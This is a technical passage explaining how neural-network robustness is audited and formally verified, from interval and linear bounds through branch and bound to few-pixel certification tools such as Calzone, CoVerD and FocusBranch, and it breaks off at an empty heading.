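*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such audits work for any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system behaves in practice. Queries to the finished product also test the resizing, filtering and other software around the network, which a proof about the weights alone can miss. This is a good reason to require black-box tests, but not to accept them as proof of robustness.

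Developers have several reasons to withhold the weights. A leak would expose trade secrets and might help people misuse the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that even access to gradients and internal values can help an evaluator reconstruct parts of a model. Casper and colleagues add that a thorough audit may reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation or create legal liability. They also report that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than source code access, such as testing inputs and outputs. That argument is wrong for local robustness on large perturbation sets.

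*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outside evaluators' access still depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to black-box queries. Evaluators had rarely, if ever, received access to model internals.

The risk of leaks justifies controlling white-box access, but it does not require developers to refuse it. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their programs on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors accept legal duties of confidentiality. Even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of internal values.

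A robustness audit could reveal much less than that. The auditor could run a verification program on the developer's servers and take away only a list of the images it certified. The auditor would also need evidence that the verified weights are the ones in the deployed product, because comparing the two systems' answers on a sample of images would not show that they agree on all other images.

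## Bounding the output over all inputs at once

A verification program uses the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, including colour values between the 8-bit steps. A positive bound certifies that no perturbation in the set changes the classification, but a bound of zero or less usually doesn't settle whether one does. Methods differ in how close their bounds are to the true minimum and how long they take.

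### One example, three methods

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, which apply the common bend ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The margin is h₁ − h₂ + c, where c is a constant.

Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + c = c − 1. No input produces this combination, since h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

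Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The input to h₂ can have either sign, so the bend matters there. A straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, −1 and 1, lies on or above it everywhere in between:

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

Substituting this line for h₂ gives

margin ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + c − 0.5

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so the bound is c − 0.5.

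The third method splits the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ + c. Where x₁ < x₂, h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + c. Neither can fall below c, and the margin equals c when both inputs are 0, so c is the true minimum.

| Constant c | Intervals | Linear bounds | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any c | c − 1 | c − 0.5 | c |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
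| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With c = 0.6, intervals fail to certify the network but linear bounds succeed. With c = 0.4, only splitting succeeds. With c = −0.1, the network is not robust, and splitting finds an input where it fails. The other two methods give a negative bound for both c = 0.4 and c = −0.1, so a negative bound from either method doesn't show whether the network is robust.

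All three methods are sound, because none gives a bound above the true minimum, but only splitting is complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classifies the methods used on real networks in the same way.

### Intervals in a full network

Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and add constants. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The intervals after the layer are then

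new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where W is the grid of weights, b is the list of constants, and |W| is W with all minus signs removed. In the two-input network, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and radius 1. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the interval of its output.

The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, however many images the perturbation set contains.

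The rule is exact for the first layer, because the pixels vary independently. For the linear model with 3,072 weights of size 0.05, it gives a largest drop in the margin of 0.60, the same as the direct calculation. In later layers, several values depend on the same pixels, but the rule treats them as if they varied independently. Suppose one layer turns x and y into x + y and x − y, and the next recovers x and y by taking half the sum and half the difference of those values. If x and y range from −1 to 1, the intervals after the second layer run from −2 to 2. Ten such pairs of layers would leave x and y unchanged but make their intervals 1,024 times too wide.

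Bounding the margin directly, instead of each class's score separately, avoids some of this loss. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) work through a small network whose first score is at least 1 and whose second is at most 2. From those limits alone, the margin could be as low as −1. But the first score is p + q + 1 and the second is q, so the margin is p + 1. Since p is the output of a ReLU, the margin is at least 1.

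To use this shortcut, Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of the two scores into the last layer. With ten classes, a verifier computes bounds on nine differences, one for each wrong class, and takes the lowest as the bound on the margin.

### Linear bounds in a full network

A method that carries formulas from layer to layer loses nothing at the weighted sums, because terms that cancel in the network also cancel in the formulas. It loses accuracy only at the bends, and only at some of them. Let l and u be a lower and an upper limit on a ReLU's input z. If l is at least 0, the unit passes z on unchanged. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0. The unit is stable in both cases and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and the smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle:

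h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the standard relaxation of a ReLU. Its upper side is the line used for h₂ in the example.

Two nearly identical methods use this triangle. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh and colleagues introduced DeepPoly. Both work backwards from the margin:

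1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable unit's output with a straight line. Use a line below the ReLU if the unit's weight in the sum is positive, and the line above it if the weight is negative, so that the sum can only go down.
3. Express that layer's inputs in terms of the outputs of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the pixel values remain.
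5. Give every colour value its worst setting within the perturbation set.

The last step is easy because the remaining formula is linear. For an ℓ∞ ball, the largest drop is ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For a pixel budget, Deng and colleagues subtract only the largest single-pixel contributions.

The triangle has two lower sides, but each method uses only one lower line per unit, because keeping both would make the number of formulas grow too fast from layer to layer. Each method uses either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line.

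The method also needs the limits l and u for every unit, which it finds by applying the same backward procedure to each earlier layer in turn. For m layers of n units, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ steps. In 2018 it could bound a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. It also handles smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, with tangent lines.

However, the certificates covered only very small changes. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units, CROWN certified an average ε of 0.00169, less than half of one 8-bit colour step, against one randomly chosen wrong class.

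### Choosing better slopes

*Fastened CROWN* (2019) notes that the lower line h ≥ αz is valid and as tight as possible for any slope α from 0 to 1, and that tighter lines at the units sometimes produce a looser final bound. Choosing the line with the smallest area is therefore only a rule of thumb.

For example, suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.3 and z ranges from −1 to 1. With α = 0, the lower bound is −0.5z + 0.3, which falls to −0.2 at z = 1. With α = 1, it is 0.5z + 0.3, which falls to −0.2 at z = −1. With α = 0.5, the z terms cancel and the bound is 0.3, the true minimum.

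*Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a method, now known as α-CROWN, that searches for good slopes by following the gradient of the bound. The search may not find the best slopes, but every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can stop searching at any time.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

The upper side of the triangle is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the gap is 0.5, which is how far the linear bound fell short in the two-input example. With l = −2 and u = 2, it is 1. Looser limits on one layer therefore create larger gaps, which loosen the limits on the next layer. Wider limits are also more likely to include zero, so more units count as unstable.

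In the network that Singh and colleagues analyse, the bounds overestimate the true range within two layers. One unit in the second hidden layer receives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2, but linear bounds give 3 and intervals give 4. Every later calculation that uses this unit starts from the overestimate.

### The limits of convex relaxation

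In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether more exact calculation could make up for the triangle's looseness. They used more than 22 CPU-years to find the best bounds that this kind of relaxation allows, on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. These bounds did not significantly narrow the gap between what fast verifiers could certify and what attacks could break, so most of the gap did not come from the shortcuts that fast verifiers take.

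The two-input network with c = 0.4 has the same problem. When both inputs are 0, the triangle allows h₂ to be 0.5, although the real unit outputs 0. Any method that accepts every point in the triangle must therefore allow a margin of −0.1, even if its arithmetic is exact.

A different relaxation can give a tighter bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one unit at a time, but its region depends on each of the unit's inputs, while the triangle depends only on their weighted sum. In the example, x₂ is never negative, so x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed x₁, and h₂ ≤ x₁. Substituting this bound on h₂ gives a margin of at least x₂ + c. The lower bound is then c, which is exact and requires no splitting.

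Other methods bound groups of units together or use semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimisation that can capture more of the relations between units. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Beta-CROWN* that one semidefinite method took two to three hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to check one image against one wrong class. This approach is also limited because computing the tightest convex relaxation of an entire network is no easier than verifying it exactly.

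### Exact answers from yes-or-no variables

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent each bend exactly. Mixed-integer programming is a well-developed kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. They give each unstable unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≥ 0

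If a = 1, the first two conditions force h to equal z. If a = 0, the last two force h to be 0. A general-purpose solver searches for an input in the perturbation set that makes the network's answer wrong. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions would describe the triangle again, so the exact problem differs from the relaxed one only in requiring a to be 0 or 1.

Given enough time, this method either certifies an image or produces an adversarial example. It can find errors that strong attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network classified correctly after a gradient attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search found an altered version, within the same limit of ε = 0.1, that the network classified as a two.

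Because the method covers real-valued inputs, an adversarial example that it finds may contain colour values that no 8-bit file can store.

Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, mainly because a large share of the units were stable and needed no yes-or-no variable. Their program first calculates bounds with interval arithmetic, then uses slower linear programming only for units that might still be unstable.

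Tight bounds greatly reduce the later search. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.1, the program took 3.5 seconds per image on average and examined about two cases. With looser bounds that held for all possible images, not just those in the ball, it took 58 seconds and examined about 650 cases.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can split on the signs of units in a similar way but use fast linear bounds in place of the general-purpose solver. The best-known program of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the contest described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In outline, it works as follows:

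1. Bound the margin over the whole perturbation set, using optimised slopes. If the bound is positive, stop.
2. Choose an unstable unit and split the set into the part where the unit's input is zero or more and the part where it is negative. The unit needs no relaxation in either part.
3. Bound the margin over each part, and set aside every part with a positive bound.
4. Split the remaining parts again, until none is left or time runs out.

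If no part is left to check, the network is robust on that image. Once every unstable unit in a part has a fixed sign, the margin there is linear and the program can find its exact minimum, so the method is complete.

For the two-input network, knowing what h₂ does in each part was enough. Often the program must also use the condition that defines the part. Suppose that where x₁ − x₂ is negative, the program's only lower bound on the margin is x₂ − x₁ + 0.3. If it minimises this formula over all inputs between 0 and 1, it gets −0.7 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but that point lies in the other part, because x₁ − x₂ is positive there.

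Wang and colleagues solve this by adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the formula, where β is zero or more. The added term is never positive in this part, so the new formula is still a valid lower bound there for every such β. With β = 1, the inputs cancel and the bound is 0.3. The program adjusts β by following the gradient, as it does for the slopes.

Earlier verifiers enforced these conditions with linear programming, which gives good bounds but is slow and hard to run on a GPU. On one CIFAR-10 network, such a verifier examined about 1,000 parts per case, took 39 minutes on average, and ran out of time on 36% of cases. With the same rule for choosing which unit to split, the β method examined about 510,000 parts per case, took under four minutes on average, and ran out of time on 6%. A better rule, which calculates the effect of a few promising splits before choosing one, cut the average time to two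 minutes and the timeouts to 3%. Part of the difference between the verifiers comes from hardware, since the older one did not use a GPU.

The program can also stop early and report the lowest bound among the parts it has reached, and that bound is still sound. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, CROWN alone certified 16.0% of images, while branch and bound, with some help from mixed-integer programming, certified 69.9%. Attacks put the upper limit for any method at 84.2%, so about one image in seven remained undecided.

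Developers are still reducing the number of parts that these programs must examine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes portions of a part once they are known to be safe. On one control engineering task, this addition cut the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half.

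All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to allow for rounding, and warn that some other verifiers can miss failures because they ignore it.

### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. In the two-input network with c = 0.4, splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 gives two boxes. In the first, x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 0.5, and the linear bound is about 0.07. In the second, it runs from −0.5 to 1, and the bound is about 0.23. Both bounds are positive, so the verifier certifies the network without fixing the sign of any unit.

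*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to apply this method to control systems. The relaxations get tighter as the boxes shrink, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Splitting also helps with changes that depend on a single number. To certify an image against rotation, Singh and colleagues divide the range of angles into small pieces and bound the network's output over each one.

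The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does with a grid of queries, so verifiers for image networks usually split on the signs of units instead.

### Why exact checking stays hard

If k units are unstable, there are 2ᵏ ways to fix their signs, and in the worst case a verifier has to check them all. The collision avoidance networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified in *Reluplex* have 300 ReLUs each, so each network has up to about 2×10⁹⁰ sign combinations. With 100,000 unstable units there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰³, far more than the number of 8-bit images in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

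Verification often succeeds anyway because many combinations cannot occur, and one positive bound can prove the property for an enormous number of combinations at once. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the ReLUs, and they used it to prove several safety properties of the collision avoidance networks.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, including thousands of problems in scheduling, logic and design that people have studied for decades.

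The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "P or Q or not R", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Any such puzzle can be turned into a question about a network's margin. The following version is slightly simpler than the one in *Reluplex*:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false.
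2. For the clause "P or Q or not R", add the term ReLU(r − p − q) to the margin. When the inputs are 0 or 1, this term is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Treat the other clauses in the same way.
3. For each input x, add the term x − ReLU(2x − 1). It is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

No term is negative, so the margin is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, and positive otherwise. The network is therefore robust over this set exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could always verify networks quickly could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

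The proof published in 2017 needed repairs. The part meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1 also allows 0.5, and setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause count as true. The argument that solutions are quick to check also lacked a limit on the size of the numbers in a solution.

The result holds. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that reachability is already NP-complete for networks with a single layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version, adds the missing limit.

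Bounding removes the need to list inputs, but it cannot guarantee a quick answer. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, any sound verifier that always finishes quickly must leave some robust networks uncertified. This limit does not determine how often that happens on networks people train, which the developer can influence.

### Training a network for tight bounds

A developer can train a network so that its bounds are tight, which is known as certified training. Gowal and colleagues calculate interval bounds on the class scores during training, then build the worst combination that the bounds allow, with the correct class at its lowest possible score and every other class at its highest. Training minimises

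κ × (loss on the original scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

where the loss measures how badly a set of scores fits the correct answer, and κ sets the balance between the two aims.

Training is unstable if the worst-case term has its full effect from the start. The training schedule therefore begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises ε to its target.

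Interval bounds are usually far too loose for an ordinary network, but training changes the weights until the bounds become useful. For example, training can avoid pairs of layers like the one that turned x and y into x + y and x − y and back, since these pairs widen the intervals without helping classification.

Earlier work had suggested that certified training needed tighter relaxations, which take more computation. Intervals did better, partly because they take little enough computation to use on larger networks and to allow many trial runs. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the share of test images without a certificate fell from 78.22%, the best earlier result for a single network, to 67.96%.

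A network trained with one kind of bound can be hard to verify with another. To compare the networks fairly, Gowal and colleagues tested them all with a mixed-integer solver. They counted an image as a failure if the solver ran out of time and a simpler relaxation could not certify it.

Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the linear model with weights of 0.05, removing half of the 3,072 weights would halve the largest drop in the margin, from 0.60 to 0.30, but the model would lose whatever those weights contributed to the right answer. Similarly, certified training discourages a deep network from using faint patterns that help it classify ordinary photographs but can be erased by a small change. Accuracy falls further as ε grows, because the network must withstand larger changes and can use fewer of these patterns.

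Robust training can leave accuracy well below that of ordinary networks. Two vision transformers that Ladner and colleagues trained for robustness classify 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary convolutional networks that Su and colleagues attacked reached 83 to 87%. Certified training explains at most part of this difference, because the transformers were deliberately shallow and narrow, and their training relied mainly on adversarial examples, with a small interval term for the more accurate one.

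## Certifying against changes to one or a few pixels

Linear bounds are tightest when few inputs vary, and a one-pixel change to a colour image varies only three. A verifier can therefore handle each pixel position separately. It lets that pixel's red, green and blue values range from 0 to 1, keeps the rest of the image fixed, and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive at all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image, changing one pixel cannot produce a wrong answer. This requires solving 1,024 bounding problems, whereas an exhaustive test would run the network on 1.7×10¹⁰ images.

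### One position at a time

The two-input network from the previous section shows why this helps. Suppose its inputs are two grey pixels, both with brightness 0.5, and c = 0.4. When both inputs could vary, the linear method gave a bound of −0.1 and failed to certify the network. If only x₁ varies, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of −1 to 1, and the same method gives a bound of 0.9. If only x₂ varies, it gives 0.4. Both bounds are exact, and because they are positive, the network withstands any change to one pixel.

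In a convolutional network with 3×3 filters, changing one pixel affects at most nine positions in the first layer's grid. The verifier has exact values for every other position in that layer, so it needs no relaxation there. This advantage shrinks with depth because the change spreads until any unit may be unstable.

If the bound at a position is zero or less, the verifier can split the range of colours into smaller boxes, which takes little compute with only three inputs, or use a mixed-integer solver. If the network receives only 8-bit values, the tester can also run it on all 16.8 million colours of that pixel. At a million runs a second, this takes 17 seconds per position.

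### All positions in one pass

A faster method bounds the margin over all pixel positions at once. It computes a linear lower bound on the margin backwards through the network, as in CROWN or DeepPoly, then calculates how far each pixel could lower that bound.

Suppose the coefficients of one pixel are 0.6 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.2 for blue, and its current values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The worst new colour has no red, full green and no blue. It lowers the bound by 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.90, which is the pixel's contribution. If the attacker can change up to t pixels, the verifier subtracts the t largest contributions from the bound's value at the original image.

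Suppose that value is 1.5 and the three largest contributions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. With one changed pixel, the margin is at least 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, so the image is certified against one-pixel changes. With two, the bound is 1.5 − 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.1, so a two-pixel change might or might not alter the prediction.

In a real network, the linear bound depends on the budget because the verifier uses the same subtraction to find the limits of every intermediate unit. For the two grey pixels and a budget of one, the bound is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.15. Its value at the original image is 1.15, and the pixels' contributions are 0.25 and 0.75. Subtracting the larger contribution shows that the margin is at least 0.4. With a budget of two, the relaxation of h₂ is looser, and the lower bound on the margin is −0.1 again.

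Two groups of researchers proposed this method in 2020 for greyscale images with values between 0 and 1. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extended it to colour images and other ranges of values. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a software library that includes the method, reported some images as verified even though they had known adversarial examples. The mathematics was sound, but the code was written for inputs between 0 and 1, and many networks first rescale their inputs to a wider range.

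Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested how often one pass is enough when only one pixel may change. They used the first 100 test images for each of eight networks and compared the results with Calzone's, a slower but complete verifier. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Network | Correctly classified | Robust to one-pixel changes | Certified in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
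| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| The same design, trained on adversarial examples | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

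The third column shows how many images are proved safe against every one-pixel change for each network, which a failed one-pixel attack cannot establish. For the CIFAR-10 network, this is 61 of the 70 correctly classified images.

The one-pass method proved none of the 61. It uses a single relaxation for every position, so it treats a unit as unstable if at least one pixel could change the sign of its input. The bound therefore includes errors from units all over the image, although each pixel affects only some of them. The problem is worse for convolutional networks because each first-layer unit depends on only a few pixels, and changing one of them can change the unit's input a lot. In a fully connected network, every unit depends on every pixel, so one pixel usually contributes only a small part of a unit's input.

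### Why several pixels are harder

If an attacker can change only one pixel, the failure of the one-pass method hardly matters, because a verifier has time to check each position separately. If the attacker could change more pixels, the verifier would have to check every combination of positions.

| Pixels changed | Choices in a 28×28 image | Choices in a 32×32 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 1,024 |
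| 2 | 306,936 | 523,776 |
| 3 | 8.0×10⁷ | 1.8×10⁸ |
| 4 | 1.6×10¹⁰ | 4.6×10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 2.4×10¹² | 9.3×10¹² |
| 6 | 3.2×10¹⁴ | 1.6×10¹⁵ |

Bounding still greatly reduces the work, because the number of problems doesn't depend on the number of possible colours. Changing two pixels of a CIFAR-10 image gives about 1.5×10²⁰ altered images but only 523,776 bounding problems, one for each pair of pixels. At a thousand problems a second, those would take nine minutes. At that rate, three pixels of an MNIST image would take 22 hours, four would take six months and five would take 77 years.

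The shape of the perturbation set is another obstacle. Most verifiers work with convex sets such as boxes, but the set of images reachable by changing a limited number of pixels is not convex. Each colour value can reach both 0 and 1 somewhere in this set, so the smallest box around it contains every possible image. Certifying the network over that box would require it to give every image the same label, which no useful classifier does.

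### Covering many choices with one block

A box over a limited group of pixels is more useful. Suppose a verifier lets all the pixels in a group of 50 change at once, to any colours, and still gets a positive bound. That single proof covers all 2,118,760 ways to choose five pixels from the group. The verifier needs a collection of such groups, called blocks, in which every choice of five pixels in the image falls inside at least one block. Mathematicians call this collection a covering design.

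Take four pixels, A, B, C and D, and a budget of two. There are six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The three blocks ABC, ABD and BCD cover them all:

- ABC covers AB, AC and BC.
- ABD covers AB, AD and BD.
- BCD covers BC, BD and CD.

Three proofs therefore replace six. Two triples would not be enough, because any two triples drawn from four pixels share a pair, so together they cover at most five of the six pairs.

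An MNIST image has 2.4×10¹² sets of five pixels, and a block of 50 pixels contains 2,118,760 of them, so a covering design needs at least 1.15 million such blocks. With blocks of 100 pixels, the minimum falls to about 32,000. Real designs need more because some sets fall in more than one block. Larger blocks are also harder to certify, since the proof must allow all their pixels to change together, even though the attacker can change only five.

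### Calzone

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built the verifier Calzone around this trade-off. They presented it in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, a talk at SPLASH (2023), a conference on programming. For one image, Calzone works as follows:

1. Draw random blocks of many sizes, try to certify each one, and record how often this succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Use these figures to calculate which sequence of block sizes should take the least time.
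3. Cover the whole image with blocks of the first size, and bound the margin over each block's box.
4. If the bound for a block is not positive, cover that block with smaller blocks and try those.
5. If a block has shrunk to the size of the budget and still fails, give it to a mixed-integer solver.

The solver in the last step either proves the block safe or returns an adversarial example, so Calzone is complete. Large blocks can be worth trying even if most of them fail. Covering every set of five pixels in an 80-pixel block would take at least 37 blocks of 40 pixels, and a failed attempt requires computing only one extra bound.

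Calzone's designers tested it with budgets of up to five pixels. It usually took minutes, and on the hardest cases it took hours.

### CoVerD and uneven blocks

The most economical covering designs have almost no overlap, but they exist only for certain numbers of points. The smallest well-known example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven blocks:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

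Seven points form 21 pairs, each block covers three pairs, and every pair appears in exactly one block. Larger designs of this kind come from finite geometry. Images rarely have the right number of pixels for one of these designs, and Calzone also required blocks of equal size.

CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), drops the requirement that all sets have equal size, so it can take a design with too many points and delete the surplus. Deleting point 7 from the Fano plane leaves 123, 145, 16, 246, 25, 34 and 356. These four triples and three pairs still cover each of the 15 pairs of the remaining six points exactly once.

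Uneven block sizes make planning harder, because a design may contain a few very large blocks that are bound to fail. Building every candidate design to check its block sizes would take too much time and memory, so CoVerD uses formulas to predict their spread. In the small example, each block keeps on average six-sevenths of its three points, or about 2.57, matching the average size of the seven blocks above. CoVerD combines such predictions with the success rates of sampled blocks and builds only the design predicted to be fastest.

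In one run with a budget of four pixels, CoVerD started from 292,561 blocks. It broke up the blocks that failed and computed 659,326 bounds in total, about one for every 24,000 choices of four pixels. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at four pixels and 5.1 times as fast at five. It also certified some images against six-pixel changes within 42 minutes.

### The tightest convex enclosure

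CoVerD bounded the margin over each block's box, as though an attacker could change all the pixels in the block. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen asked how much tighter a convex enclosure could be if it accounted for the limit on how many pixels the attacker can change. They worked out the convex hull of the perturbation set, which is the smallest convex set containing it.

In a greyscale image, each pixel's change is the distance its value has moved, as a fraction of the distance from its starting value to the limit in that direction. A pixel that starts at 0.8 has moved a quarter of the way to 0 if it drops to 0.6, and half of the way to 1 if it rises to 0.9. The hull for a budget of t contains exactly the images whose values stay within their range and whose fractions add up to no more than t. With a budget of one, the hull includes images in which two pixels have each moved halfway. For a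 colour image, each pixel counts with the largest of its three fractions.

The minimum of a linear function over a set is the same as its minimum over the convex hull. Subtracting the t largest contributions therefore gives the best result that any convex enclosure allows for a given linear bound. With the earlier numbers, a budget of two and a block of just those three pixels, the possible enclosures compare as follows:

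| Enclosure | Amount subtracted from 1.5 | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Box | All contributions: 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Limit on the sum of fractions alone | Twice the largest: 2 × 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Convex hull | The two largest: 0.9 + 0.7 | −0.1 |

The enclosure in the middle row leaves out the requirement that values stay within their range, so the whole budget can go to one pixel, moving it twice as far as its range allows. In an image with many pixels, this enclosure has almost the same volume as the hull, but its bounds are much worse because the tiny extra volume lies in sharp corners, where linear functions take their extreme values. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tests with budgets above four pixels, this enclosure certified fewer blocks than the plain box did.

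They then added the new bound to CoVerD, so that the program assumed only t changed pixels in each block. Larger blocks then passed, so the program needed fewer of them. On the hardest cases from the CoVerD evaluation, the combined tool was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast as CoVerD alone, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was slower only on some cases that both versions finished within minutes. These runs used eight GPUs and allowed five hours per image.

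### FocusBranch

In all these tools, a block must contain every changed pixel. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026, also allows some changed pixels to lie outside. Each of its subproblems has a group of pixels, called the focus set, and a level l. With a budget of t changed pixels, at most t − l may lie outside the focus set.

For an image with eight pixels and a budget of four changed pixels, consider the subproblem with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2. An image with pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 changed belongs to this subproblem, because only 5 and 6 are outside the focus set. An image with pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 changed does not, because three of them (2, 4 and 5) are outside.

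At level 0 the only restriction is the budget, and the subproblem is the one-pass method. At level t every changed pixel must come from the focus set, as in the improved CoVerD. The levels in between are new. To bound the margin at level l, FocusBranch takes the l largest contributions within the focus set and then the t − l largest among all remaining pixels.

The example with the value 1.5 shows what this can save. Let pixels A and B have contributions of 0.9 and 0.7, let every other pixel have at most 0.4, and let the budget be two. One pass over the whole image gives −0.1. FocusBranch can then create one subproblem per pixel at level 1, with that pixel as the focus set:

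- For any pixel other than A and B, the bound is at least 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.2, so the subproblem is safe.
- For A, the bound is 1.5 − 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.1.
- For B, it is the same.

Every pair that contains a safe pixel is also safe, so of the 523,776 pairs in a CIFAR-10 image, only AB is left. FocusBranch bounds it separately, using limits on the hidden units that apply when only A and B change. These limits are usually tighter, so the new bound may well be positive. If it is, certifying the whole image will have taken 1,026 bounds.

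When a focus set is larger than its level, FocusBranch can also cover it with smaller sets using a covering design, as the earlier tools do. Before it starts, it samples subproblems of many sizes and levels to estimate which starting level and sequence of sizes will be fastest. If it still can't certify a set of exactly t pixels, a mixed-integer solver determines whether changing those pixels can change the network's classification. Only 7.4% of the images that FocusBranch certified in its evaluation needed the solver. Replacing the solver with α,β-CROWN, the contest-winning branch-and-bound program, made FocusBranch about ten times slower on the one small network where Deng and colleagues tried it.

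### What FocusBranch certified

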